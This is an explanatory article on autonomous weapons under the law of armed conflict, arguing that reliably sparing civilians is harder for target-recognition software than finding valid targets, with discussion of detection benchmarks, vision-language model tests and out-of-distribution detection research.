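# Why reliably sparing civilians may be harder for autonomous weapons than hitting targets

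## What the law requires and what an autonomous weapon decides

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, including landmines and systems that shoot down incoming missiles. Newer sensors and artificial intelligence allow such weapons to be used against more kinds of target and in places where civilians live. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under a UN convention on conventional weapons, but the November 2026 conference ended without a mandate for a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

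The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, requires attackers to identify the people and things they may lawfully attack and to leave everyone and everything else alone. A soldier does both with the same eyes and judgement, while an autonomous weapon has to use sensors and software. There are reasons to suspect that the second task will be much harder for the weapon than the first. Whether this is true depends on what the law requires and which of those requirements the machine has to meet.

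### Which weapons are autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, describes how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, movement, weight or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings fit a target profile. This profile is a general description of what the weapon is to hit, for example the infrared or radar signature of one type of military vehicle, together with its speed and direction. The user knows the profile, but not which particular vehicle will set off a strike, nor exactly when or where.

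The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses almost the same definition. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the philosophers Lundgren and Wood call it the "standard" view and find it among states, campaign groups and scholars on both sides of the debate. The definition is broad because it requires no minimum level of intelligence. Even a landmine, which may respond to nothing more than weight, counts as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's version, though the American directive excludes mines from its scope. In 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a similar definition for *lethal* autonomous weapons, adding that the engagement results in loss of life. Britain used a narrower definition in 2017, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no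 fully autonomous weapons.

Remotely piloted drones fall outside the standard definition of an autonomous weapon because a person actively controls the aircraft and chooses both the target and when to strike it. A drone can also have an autonomous mode, and whether it meets the definition then depends on which mode is in use.

Automatic lock-on also differs from autonomous targeting, though the line is less clear. A person chooses a particular tank, and the machine follows it and steers the warhead to it. The U.S. Department of Defense classes such weapons as semi-autonomous if an operator selected the individual target or specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks can count as a selected group, but a model of tank cannot. A "fire and forget" missile that locks on only after launch is still semi-autonomous as long as the crew's tactics make it likely that the chosen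 targets are the only ones in view when the seeker activates. Its classification therefore depends partly on how people use it rather than on how engineers built it. Similarly, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy.

Decision-support software gathers data and proposes targets to people, who then decide. The ICRC treats it as a separate subject. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, disputes that separation in *Defining Autonomy*, arguing that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. American policy on this may change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and Senator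 Ruben Gallego (2026), in a letter to the secretary of defense, warned of the risks of a rapid revision. The older distinction is still the more useful one for comparing hitting targets with sparing civilians, because it depends on whether a person looks at the particular target before the strike. A drone pilot or an officer with a list could notice that the man on the screen is a farmer, though either may miss it.

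### The rules on attack

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 for international armed conflicts.

The rule of distinction permits attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Article 48 obliges the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, at all times. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, who keep this protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including any with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage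 in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian. A tank normally qualifies by its nature, while a hotel can qualify only because of circumstances that may change, such as troops staying there.

Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the listed categories of fighter, chiefly the armed forces of a party and organised groups under a responsible command. (Army medics and chaplains serve with the armed forces but are not combatants, and the law protects them separately.) If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the same article requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

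These presumptions amount to a default setting, and the default is to hold fire. They have limits, though. The presumption about persons concerns civilian status, so it does not settle the case of a soldier who may or may not be giving up. That case falls under Article 41, which protects a person who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. A person is out of the fight who

- is in the power of the enemy,
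- clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or
- is unconscious, or so badly wounded or sick as to be incapable of self-defence,

on condition, each time, that the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The article covers anyone whom the attacker recognises to be in this state, and also anyone whom the attacker *should* recognise in the circumstances. A weapon that has no means of noticing surrender or wounds therefore gives its user no obvious excuse.

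The law forbids anyone to target civilians who take no part in the fighting, medical and religious personnel, or fighters who are out of action. All of these people are "protected persons" in a broad sense, though the Geneva Conventions also use the term more narrowly.

Proportionality applies even when the target is valid. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on what happened. It also requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit of measurement.

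Beyond these prohibitions, Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians and lists precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is a military one. They must choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit. If several objectives would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. An attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the objective is not military, that it enjoys special protection, or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty presupposes that a person or machine is still monitoring the attack after launch.

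An encyclopedia entry, *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, lists 175 parties to the treaty as of June 2025, but several military powers are not among them. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey are also outside it. Much of its content still binds these states as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states when they accept that practice as law. The ICRC, which has published its own study of customary law, pairs the treaty articles with customary rules on distinction, persons out of action, indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, and precautions. The presumption of civilian status is less firmly established as custom. The ICRC attributes it to the Protocol and describes the more general duty as assessing whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack. For a state outside the treaty, the rule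 on doubt is arguably looser than the default in Article 50.

All of these duties fall on people. The ICRC objects to saying that a weapon "decides" at all, since a human always decides to launch it. That is legally correct, but the commander chooses the target profile, area and duration in advance. Later, without any further human choice, the weapon determines whether what its sensors detect fits the profile. The ICRC concludes that the commander must judge in advance whether every strike that could follow is lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, and therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. On any reading, the commander makes the legal judgement early and in general terms, and the weapon applies it to particular people the commander has never seen.

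### Four outcomes and a threshold

Each person or object the weapon examines either is or is not a lawful target, and the weapon either strikes or holds fire, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Weapon classes it as a target | Weapon does not class it as a target |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid target** | True positive: a hit | False negative: a missed target |
| **Protected person or object** | False positive: a wrongful strike | True negative: spared |

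The rows follow the law rather than the profile, which affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose the profile describes a kind of utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over. The ICRC points out that similar trucks full of fleeing civilians could trigger the same weapon. The sensor and the software would both have worked correctly, but the strike would still be a false positive because the profile was at fault. Engineers who test only whether the weapon finds what fits its profile will miss these errors. The American term "unintended engagement" differs from a false positive. The U.S. Department of Defense defines it by what commanders and operators meant to attack, and includes unacceptable harm to bystanders.

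The table leaves out such bystanders. If a weapon classes a tank correctly, destroys it, and kills a family in the next house, the table records a hit. Under the rule of proportionality, that strike may be lawful or a crime, and better tank recognition will not help determine which. The table also leaves out physical aim, since its columns record only how the weapon classed the object. A weapon that classes a tank correctly may still hit the wrong place.

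Many recognition systems produce a score, and a designer or user sets the threshold above which the weapon treats an object as a target. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a truck with a mounted gun scores 0.9, a farm lorry with a long pipe on its roof scores 0.75, and an army truck under a tarpaulin scores 0.65. With the threshold at 0.6, the weapon strikes all three, including the farmer. At 0.8 it spares the farmer but misses the army truck. At 0.7 it strikes the farmer and misses the army truck. No threshold gets all three right, because the lorry's score is between those of the two military vehicles.

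In general, a higher threshold produces the same number of false positives or fewer, and the same number of false negatives or more. Changing the threshold therefore trades one kind of error for the other. Only better information, which separates the scores of targets and non-targets more clearly, can reduce both. A threshold so high that the weapon never fires would spare everybody but make the weapon useless. The American directive explicitly rules out that solution, because it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives.

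### What exactly is the comparison?

A weapon succeeds at hitting if it finds some valid targets, but to succeed at sparing it must make no wrongful strikes, or very few, among all the protected people it meets. This difference accounts for a good part of the difficulty. A weapon that passes over nine doubtful vehicles and destroys a tenth that is plainly a tank has still hit a valid target, whereas one that passes over nine families and strikes the tenth has failed to spare civilians.

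The standard for hitting targets is sometimes stricter. A system defending a ship against a salvo of missiles has to stop nearly all of them, because a single false negative can sink the ship. For sparing civilians, Additional Protocol I sets no permitted error rate. It forbids making civilians the object of attack and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. The "very few" standard is not in the treaty, but is used here because no weapon or human soldier is free of error.

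A fair comparison must also measure hitting targets and sparing civilians at the same threshold, rather than hitting at a permissive setting and sparing at a cautious one. The question is whether, when a weapon is set to find enough valid targets to be worth using, keeping its wrongful strikes at or near zero is harder than finding those targets.

The ICRC's analysis supports the view that sparing civilians is a different kind of problem from hitting targets. On this view, a sensor can register the shape of a tank, but whether a person may be attacked depends on conduct, intent and context, which a programmer cannot reduce to numbers in a target profile. The opposing view treats the two as a single classification problem, since anyone who can say exactly who and what is a target has also said who and what is protected.

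## How a weapon recognises a target, and how well

Both views assume that an autonomous weapon can find what its users want it to hit. It often can, but this depends on the target, the sensor and the conditions. A tank that is easy to recognise on a parade ground may be only a few grey pixels in the camera image from a drone a kilometre away.

### From sensor to strike

All autonomous weapons share a sequence of sensing, analysis and force. The 2019 paper *Target profiles* sets out this sequence. It was published by Article 36, a British organisation named after the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons. In a landmine the sequence is very short. The sensor is a pressure plate, the analysis is the compression of a spring, and the target profile of a common anti-personnel mine is a weight of more than 10 kg. An anti-vehicle mine works the same way, with a threshold of perhaps 150 kg.

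A drone that hunts tanks with a camera needs more steps:

1. The camera produces a series of images, each of them a grid of numbers for brightness and colour.
2. Detection software marks the parts of each image that probably contain an object, usually with a rectangular box.
3. Classification software gives each box a label, such as "tank" or "car", and a score. (Many modern programs detect and classify in a single pass.)
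4. Tracking software links the boxes from one image to the next, so that the weapon can follow one moving vehicle and estimate its speed and direction.
5. The weapon compares the label, the score and any other measurements with the target profile, and checks that the object is inside the permitted area.
6. If everything fits, the weapon strikes.

If the software does not detect a tank, it cannot carry out later steps such as classifying it, and the result is a false negative. A civilian in an undetected car is safe from direct attack, because the weapon does not aim at things it has not detected. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm peace research institute, found that the weapons of the time applied distinction only "in a very crude manner", by ignoring whatever did not match the target. Such a weapon spares most civilians without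 recognising any of them, but it endangers those who resemble the target or are near it.

Target-recognition software used to be fairly simple. According to *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, engineers in the 1980s began to match parts of an image against a template, such as the shape of a fighter jet. In 2017 SIPRI counted 154 systems with some ability to find targets on their own, 49 of which could attack without an operator's direct involvement. They mostly recognised tanks by shape and height, and submarines by sound. Machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, was still experimental in this field. By 2023 Kayser and Pletsch could cite the Kargu, a small Turkish attack drone that reportedly runs machine-learning software on board.

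Mistakes are harder to predict when a weapon recognises targets with a neural network instead of a template. An engineer can state what will match a template, but a neural network derives its own criteria from thousands of pictures. Article 36 warns that the things it wrongly accepts may not resemble the target in any way a person could perceive.

### What the profile contains

An anti-radiation missile homes in on radio emissions, typically from the radar of an air-defence battery, so its target profile is a type of signal. A radar has to transmit to work, which gives away its position, so crews sometimes switch it off to hide. Loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it, can wait and attack as soon as the radar comes back on. The Israeli Mini Harpy combines a detector for radar signals with a camera. Kayser and Pletsch report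 that a person watching the video approved each attack, although the manufacturer also advertised a "fully autonomous" mode without making clear what it involved.

On a warship, the target profile mainly describes how an object moves. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* describes the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected American ships since 1980 and fires 4,500 rounds a minute at incoming missiles and aircraft. It searches, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed the target. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that the gun is so automated because a missile seconds from impact leaves people too little time to react. Missiles are easy to recognise because hardly anything civilian flies straight at a warship at that speed. A later version of the gun has an added optical sensor and can also engage small fast boats, helicopters and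 drones. These all have civilian counterparts, so recognising a hostile boat is much harder than recognising a missile.

For a camera-guided drone, the profile may be a category of object. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that developers train the software on what a category looks like without showing it the particular object it will strike. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, for example, had "fuel tanks" as its category, which includes tanks at filling stations as well as army depots.

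Profiles also differ in how narrow they are. The sound of one particular enemy ship fits almost nothing else, but a weapon that relies on it may fail to react if the ship sounds slightly different that day. The heat of a vehicle engine is a crude profile that fits most of the enemy's armour, but also every car and bus in the area. Article 36 concludes that narrow profiles risk more false negatives, while crude ones put more unintended objects at risk and call for stricter control over where the weapon operates. Setting a threshold involves a similar trade-off, but this one lies in the description of the target, so a designer can make the wrong choice before the software produces any scores.

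### Why tanks and warships suit a target profile

The ICRC notes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians and often with a person supervising. These targets are all military by nature, and many have distinctive signatures. Target profiles work poorly for objects that become military only through their use or intended use, because an attacker has to work out their status from context.

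In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) uses cases like the warship to argue that distinction is often much simpler than critics of autonomous weapons suppose. He considers a war between regular armies that wear uniforms and use purpose-built equipment. An attacker who aims to destroy that equipment mainly has to determine whether an object is a tank, a jet fighter, a bunker or something similar, which Wood calls "a rather straightforward exercise in object recognition". If it is, the law usually permits an attack, subject to the rules on bystanders.

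Where Wood is right, sparing civilians is no harder than hitting targets, because a weapon that could tell tanks from everything else would use the same ability to find the tanks and to leave everything else alone. His argument is strongest for missiles in flight, which are hostile by definition, and for combat ships, which have no close civilian equivalent. It is weaker for aircraft, where it relies on military aircraft flying far faster than airliners and carrying devices that identify them as friend or foe. Military transport planes fly at about the speed of an airliner, and although a reply from such a device is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, the lack of a reply does not prove that it is an enemy.

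Wood himself names several limiting cases. Some anti-tank weapons search for vehicles by their sound or ground vibrations, and may mistake construction or farm machinery for armoured vehicles. An anti-radiation missile may home in on a civilian radar station. Russia and Ukraine, both short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and take part in assaults. The same model of van may therefore be a target, a protected medical vehicle or somebody's private vehicle.

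Wood answers that these mistakes are predictable. A commander who knows that a weapon may confuse bulldozers with tanks has to find out whether there are bulldozers in the area, and then judge whether the risk is acceptable. A particular use of the weapon may be unlawful, but the weapon itself is not. This is a reasonable account of the law. In practice, though, it leaves much of the work of sparing civilians to the commander, who has to do it in advance, using whatever is known about the machinery in the area. Wood also extends the argument to soldiers and states that machines can already recognise uniforms, though the works he cites for this date from 2016 and 2020.

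Even for equipment, the argument depends on the weapon being reliable, which in turn depends on training data. Tanks are easier to gather data on because they are built in factories in a limited number of variants, and an army can park one on a range and film it from every side. Good images are still scarce, however. In 2017 SIPRI listed the lack of training data as one of the two main obstacles to better target recognition, and said that data is lacking partly because governments often keep it secret. Researchers outside the armed forces still have few military images.

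### How well current software finds vehicles

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software trained on ordinary civilian pictures works on military ones. The team came from European research institutes and defence companies, including Kongsberg and Rheinmetall. They ran eight families of publicly available detection software on 3,316 images from 80 videos, some filmed from the air in France and others from the ground in Norway, partly in snow. The images contained 5,414 marked people and 5,269 marked vehicles, ranging from T-72 tanks to vans, and some were partly hidden by trees or rain. The images have never been public, so none of the programs could have been trained on them.

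To suit programs trained on civilian pictures, the researchers merged tanks, howitzers, cars and vans into a single class called "vehicle", so the test did not penalise a program that could not tell a family car from a T-72 tank. The scores therefore measure only how well the software finds vehicles and people, not how well it tells military vehicles from civilian ones. The researchers acknowledge that a human operator would still have to judge whether a detected vehicle or person was a threat.

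They scored the programs by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of things classed as targets that really are targets, or in this test the share of a program's boxes that are correct. A higher threshold usually raises precision, but the program then misses more objects. Average precision takes this into account by averaging the precision over the whole range, from finding a few of the objects to finding all of them. A box is correct only if it overlaps sufficiently with a box that a person has drawn around the object:

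overlap = area that the two boxes share ÷ total area that they cover together

The lenient version of the score requires an overlap of at least 0.5, while the strict version averages the results for minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

Even on the lenient score, the best program reached only 29.3 overall. On the strict score, the best result was 58.9 for large objects (covering more than 96 by 96 pixels) but 8.1 for small ones (less than 32 by 32). No program reached 10 for small objects seen from the air.

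An object quickly becomes smaller in a camera's image as distance increases. Suppose a drone's camera has a 40-degree field of view and the software reduces each image to 640 pixels across, the size used in this study. At 1,000 metres the image covers a width of about 730 metres, so a vehicle 7 metres long takes up about six pixels. At 100 metres it takes up about 60, and at 40 metres about 150. Real weapons can use zoom lenses and sharper images, or fly closer. The software may therefore detect a tank on a later pass after missing it from far away, but a strike on the wrong vehicle can't be undone.

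People were easier to find than vehicles at close range. Finding large images of people was the only task on which any program scored above 60 on the strict measure. If autonomous weapons have trouble sparing people, it is unlikely to be because the software cannot find a person a few dozen metres away. The software would also have to work out who that person is and what they are doing, which the study did not test.

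Training the software for one setting can also make it worse in another. The researchers gave the programs extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities and suburbs, then repeated the test. On the lenient score, one of the best programs improved from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial images but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on ground images. All the aerial images came from France and all the ground images from Norway, so the test cannot separate the effect of the viewpoint from that of the landscape or the snow.

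These figures probably understate what an army could achieve. None of the programs had special training on military images, which the researchers conclude is still essential. The scoring also penalised errors that would not matter to an attacker. Some programs found a tank but left its gun barrel out of the box they drew around it, which reduced the overlap. The results are best read as a measure of what anyone can do with free software, and they are poor even without enemy camouflage.

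### Asking a model to name the vehicle

Vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in text, offer one way around the shortage of military images, because their general training already includes a good deal about tanks. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) tested thirteen models of this general kind. The researchers, from Johns Hopkins University and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, used a conventional detector to find anything that might be a vehicle, cut out that part of the image, and asked the model to name it. One set of 2,595 images showed eight classes of military vehicle at distances of one to five kilometres.

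The three strongest models did best when they had a list of possible answers and instructions to reason through the vehicle's features first. They then named the following percentages correctly:

| Distance | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 73.6 | 73.7 | 72.5 |
| 2,000 m | 73.5 | 70.4 | 66.1 |
| 3,000–5,000 m | 36.4 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. The researchers also found large models difficult to use in real time and suggested using them to train smaller, faster ones.

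Accuracy of this kind counts every mistake equally, but the law does not. On a thermal image, one model at first mistook an armoured personnel carrier for a tank. An attacker could lawfully strike either, but mistaking a tractor for a tank could kill a farmer. Every class in the long-distance set was military, so that test could not measure how often a model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. A smaller set of 200 computer-generated desert scenes did mix five general classes of vehicle with three military ones, and the best model identified 73.3 per cent correctly. But that figure combines all types of error, so we cannot tell from it how many civilian vehicles were classified as military.

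The researchers also added simulated rain to the desert scenes. In one badly degraded image, GPT-4o identified a tank as a boat, citing its curved hull and the water around it. When the models had no list of answers to choose from, rain reduced the accuracy of all thirteen by between 2.96 and 3.03 percentage points. Every model also scored almost exactly six points higher on the desert scenes than on a separate set of road images. Independent measurements are rarely so uniform, so the study's exact numbers deserve caution. The sharp decline in accuracy at long range is more believable because it agrees with what Liezenga and colleagues found for small objects.

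### The test near Bakhmut

A weapon that scores poorly on hard images can still kill people. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a test from about two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line in what he called "Terminator mode", searched for targets with onboard software, and attacked without any link to an operator. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, pilots later sent other drones to inspect the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

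The evidence is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Kokhanovskyy alone and notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine has no weapons in service that select and attack targets without human involvement. Whether the reported deaths were the first autonomous killings, as is commonly said, also depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition includes landmines, which have killed people for generations. A group of flying weapons that used AI to search for people to attack would be new.

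If the account is accurate, it shows that such drones can hit something, though not how reliably. The published accounts do not state how many of the ten found a target, how many failed, or what else was in the area, and they contain even less information about sparing people who should not be attacked. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice of the New Scientist report, describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area, and Kokhanovskyy said that "we know everything will be dead". With such a crude target profile, any protection for civilians came from choosing an area where nobody expected them to be. A wounded soldier lying there would presumably have fitted the profile as well as one still fighting.

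## Why civilians are harder to define for a machine than targets are

If everything a weapon encounters is either a lawful target or not, a single classifier with one threshold can determine both when to strike and when to hold fire. Hitting targets and sparing civilians would then be the same classification problem.

The argument also applies when sensors improve. Suppose a better thermal camera raises the scores of tanks from around 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers those of tractors from around 0.5 to 0.3. Both are then further from a threshold of 0.6, so the weapon misses fewer tanks and strikes fewer tractors. An army has its own reasons to avoid striking tractors, because a munition used on a tractor is no longer available for a tank.

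The usual measure of such software, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), treats targets and non-targets alike. It is the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. If we reverse the scores to measure how well the software picks out non-targets, we get the same number, so AUROC alone can't show that software is good at hitting targets but bad at sparing non-targets.

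The argument holds only if designers have examples that represent both groups, the sensor data contain the facts that decide which group an object belongs to, and users hold both tasks to the same standard. These conditions are roughly met when missiles are flying at a warship, but often aren't where civilians live.

### A class without a signature

Article 50 defines civilians only by exclusion. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for the UN talks, objected that the law therefore offers no definition of a civilian "that can be translated into a recognition algorithm". Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied artificial intelligence for decades, argued that designers must spell out the conditions under which a machine acts, whereas the law relies on people to judge the situation in front of them.

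A negative definition such as "not a tank" is difficult for modern recognition software because the software learns from examples, and the possible examples of things that are not tanks are endless. A rule that identified tanks exactly would avoid this difficulty, since it would also identify everything that is not a tank.

A designer can make a nearly complete list of targets. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) describes MSTAR, a standard set of aerial radar images of ten types of military vehicle, taken from several angles. An army that knows which vehicles its enemy uses can add each type to such a set. The paper also uses a set of satellite images of aircraft, sorted into six types of airliner, such as the Boeing 737, and a seventh class called "other".

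Civilian pictures are far easier to obtain than military ones, but designers have no way of knowing whether their collection is complete. It may contain a million cars but no combine harvester of the make that farmers use in the region where war breaks out, or it may contain harvesters but none with a family riding on top. The software will eventually encounter something that was missing from its training data, and it will have to respond in some way.

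### How software rejects what it does not know

Most tests of recognition software assume that every object in the test belongs to a class the software knows, which researchers call the closed-set assumption. Open-set recognition drops that assumption. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines it as sorting familiar objects into the right classes while also detecting and rejecting unfamiliar ones. Out-of-distribution detection only separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A weapon trained on military vehicles ought to reject every civilian object as unfamiliar.

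The simplest method uses the software's own confidence. A neural network produces a raw score for each class it knows, and a formula called softmax converts these into shares that add up to 1:

share of a class = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all classes

The largest share serves as the confidence. If it is below a threshold, the software rejects the object as unknown. Here are three invented cases for a network that knows only tanks, troop carriers and howitzers:

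| Object | Raw score: tank | Raw score: troop carrier | Raw score: howitzer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.94 |
| School bus | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Combine harvester | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.93 |

A threshold of 0.8 accepts the tank and rejects the bus, which doesn't resemble any one military class much more than the others. But it also accepts the harvester, which is large and heavy and has a long unloading pipe sticking out of its side. If the network learned to tell tanks from troop carriers by the long barrel, the pipe raises the harvester's score for tank. The confidence scores must add up to 1 across the three military classes, so an object can score high for tank just by looking more like a tank than like a troop carrier or a howitzer, even if it doesn't look much like a tank.

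Other methods measure how unusual an object is. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) records, for each class, the average and normal spread of every feature that a network extracts. For a new object, it adds up how far the features lie from the averages of the class the object seems to belong to, measured in units of the normal spread, and divides the raw score by that sum. An unusual object therefore gets a low score even if its raw score was high. In one example, a network had classified an unfamiliar shark as a hammerhead, but the shark's features were much further from the hammerhead average than those of a real hammerhead.

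This works only if the network extracts features in which the two things differ, and training does not push a classifier to learn features that its task doesn't require. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it pictures of dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs. A distance method of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Confidence-based methods also did badly on a larger scale. They were tested on fourteen networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of a thousand everyday classes, with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar pictures. On average, they also accepted more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

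Adding a class called "anything else" and filling it with civilian objects mainly protects things that resemble its examples. Li and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly put bottles and cans into the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A weapon's designers should certainly include tractors, buses and ambulances in the class, because the weapon will then spare most of them. The class does much less for civilian objects that look more like the targets than like any of its examples.

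A related technique trains the network to give low confidence to a wide range of outside pictures. It improved the rejection of unknown classes in most tests, but accuracy on distorted or otherwise altered pictures of known classes fell by more than 10 per cent. If this trade-off also occurred in a weapon, training it to spare more civilian objects would make it worse at recognising a tank in fog or snow. The better camera, by contrast, helped with both.

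### What software can learn from targets alone

These failures might just reflect immature methods. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study mathematically how far better methods could go. They assume that the software sees only familiar things during training, and they call the task learnable if some training method gets ever closer to the lowest achievable error with more examples, whichever unknowns turn up later and however common they are.

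A mathematical proof shows that no method can reliably separate familiar things from unfamiliar ones if the unfamiliar things can be anything. The main obstacle is overlap, where a familiar thing and an unfamiliar one can produce the same input. Suppose the software has learned only one class, army trucks, and some civilian trucks look exactly like them. Accepting every truck as an army truck makes no mistakes in an area with only army trucks, and rejecting every truck makes almost none in an area with almost only civilian trucks. No single rule can come close to zero errors in both areas when the trucks look alike, but a successful method would need such a rule, because training on army trucks alone gives no hint of where the weapon will be sent.

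Fang and colleagues also prove that the task can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, if the model has limited flexibility and can accept infinitely many different inputs. They show that ordinary neural networks can learn the task in this general setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition because they have a fixed number of pixels and shades, but there are so many possible images that this gives engineers little reassurance.

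They show that a suitable model can learn to detect unknowns if a minimum distance separates everything familiar from everything unfamiliar. For close look-alikes, they suggest that this may not be possible, and leave the theory open. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the work, finds similar limits when AUROC is the measure. AUROC does not depend on how common the unknowns are, so not knowing their proportion is only part of the problem. They conclude that nobody should expect a single detector to work everywhere.

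Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of training data need not be fixed in advance, which turns several negative results positive. A minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is again enough for learnability, but a mere lack of overlap is generally not. They also describe a very cautious procedure that accepts an input only if none of the unknowns still possible given the training data could have produced it, so it never accepts an unknown. However, it may reject many familiar inputs, and someone has to specify beforehand which unknowns are possible, which is much of the problem in a war zone.

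These theorems are all about what can be guaranteed, so they do not show that a particular detector will fail in a particular village. They also assume that training includes no unfamiliar examples, which is a harder position than that of a designer with many pictures of civilians. They do show that better software can be expected to learn to reject what is clearly different from a target, but has no general way to reject what is nearly the same as one.

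### Recent measurements

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have kept improving. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports AUROC values of about 0.98 to 0.99 on the ImageNet-54 benchmark. These scores are close to perfect, but AUROC averages over all thresholds and a weapon has to use one. A rival method in the same comparison, with an AUROC of 0.977, accepted 10.1 per cent of unfamiliar pictures at the threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar ones.

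A test is more realistic when the threshold is chosen beforehand, as an engineer would have to do before sending a system into the field. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) set the threshold with one collection of unknown pictures and then tested it on others. With the thousand ImageNet classes as the familiar ones, its method was the most accurate of those compared. Overall accuracy was 80 to 88 per cent, depending on the network, when the unknowns were plants, but only 69 to 79 per cent on NINCO, a collection whose makers carefully excluded the familiar classes.

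Very simple images also cause errors. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), a network that had learned the handwritten digits 0 to 5 mistook an 8 for a 3. At the 95 per cent threshold, about 44 per cent of the digits it had never seen passed as familiar. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that in large evaluations, detectors' performance often plateaus when unknown inputs share visual features with the known classes.

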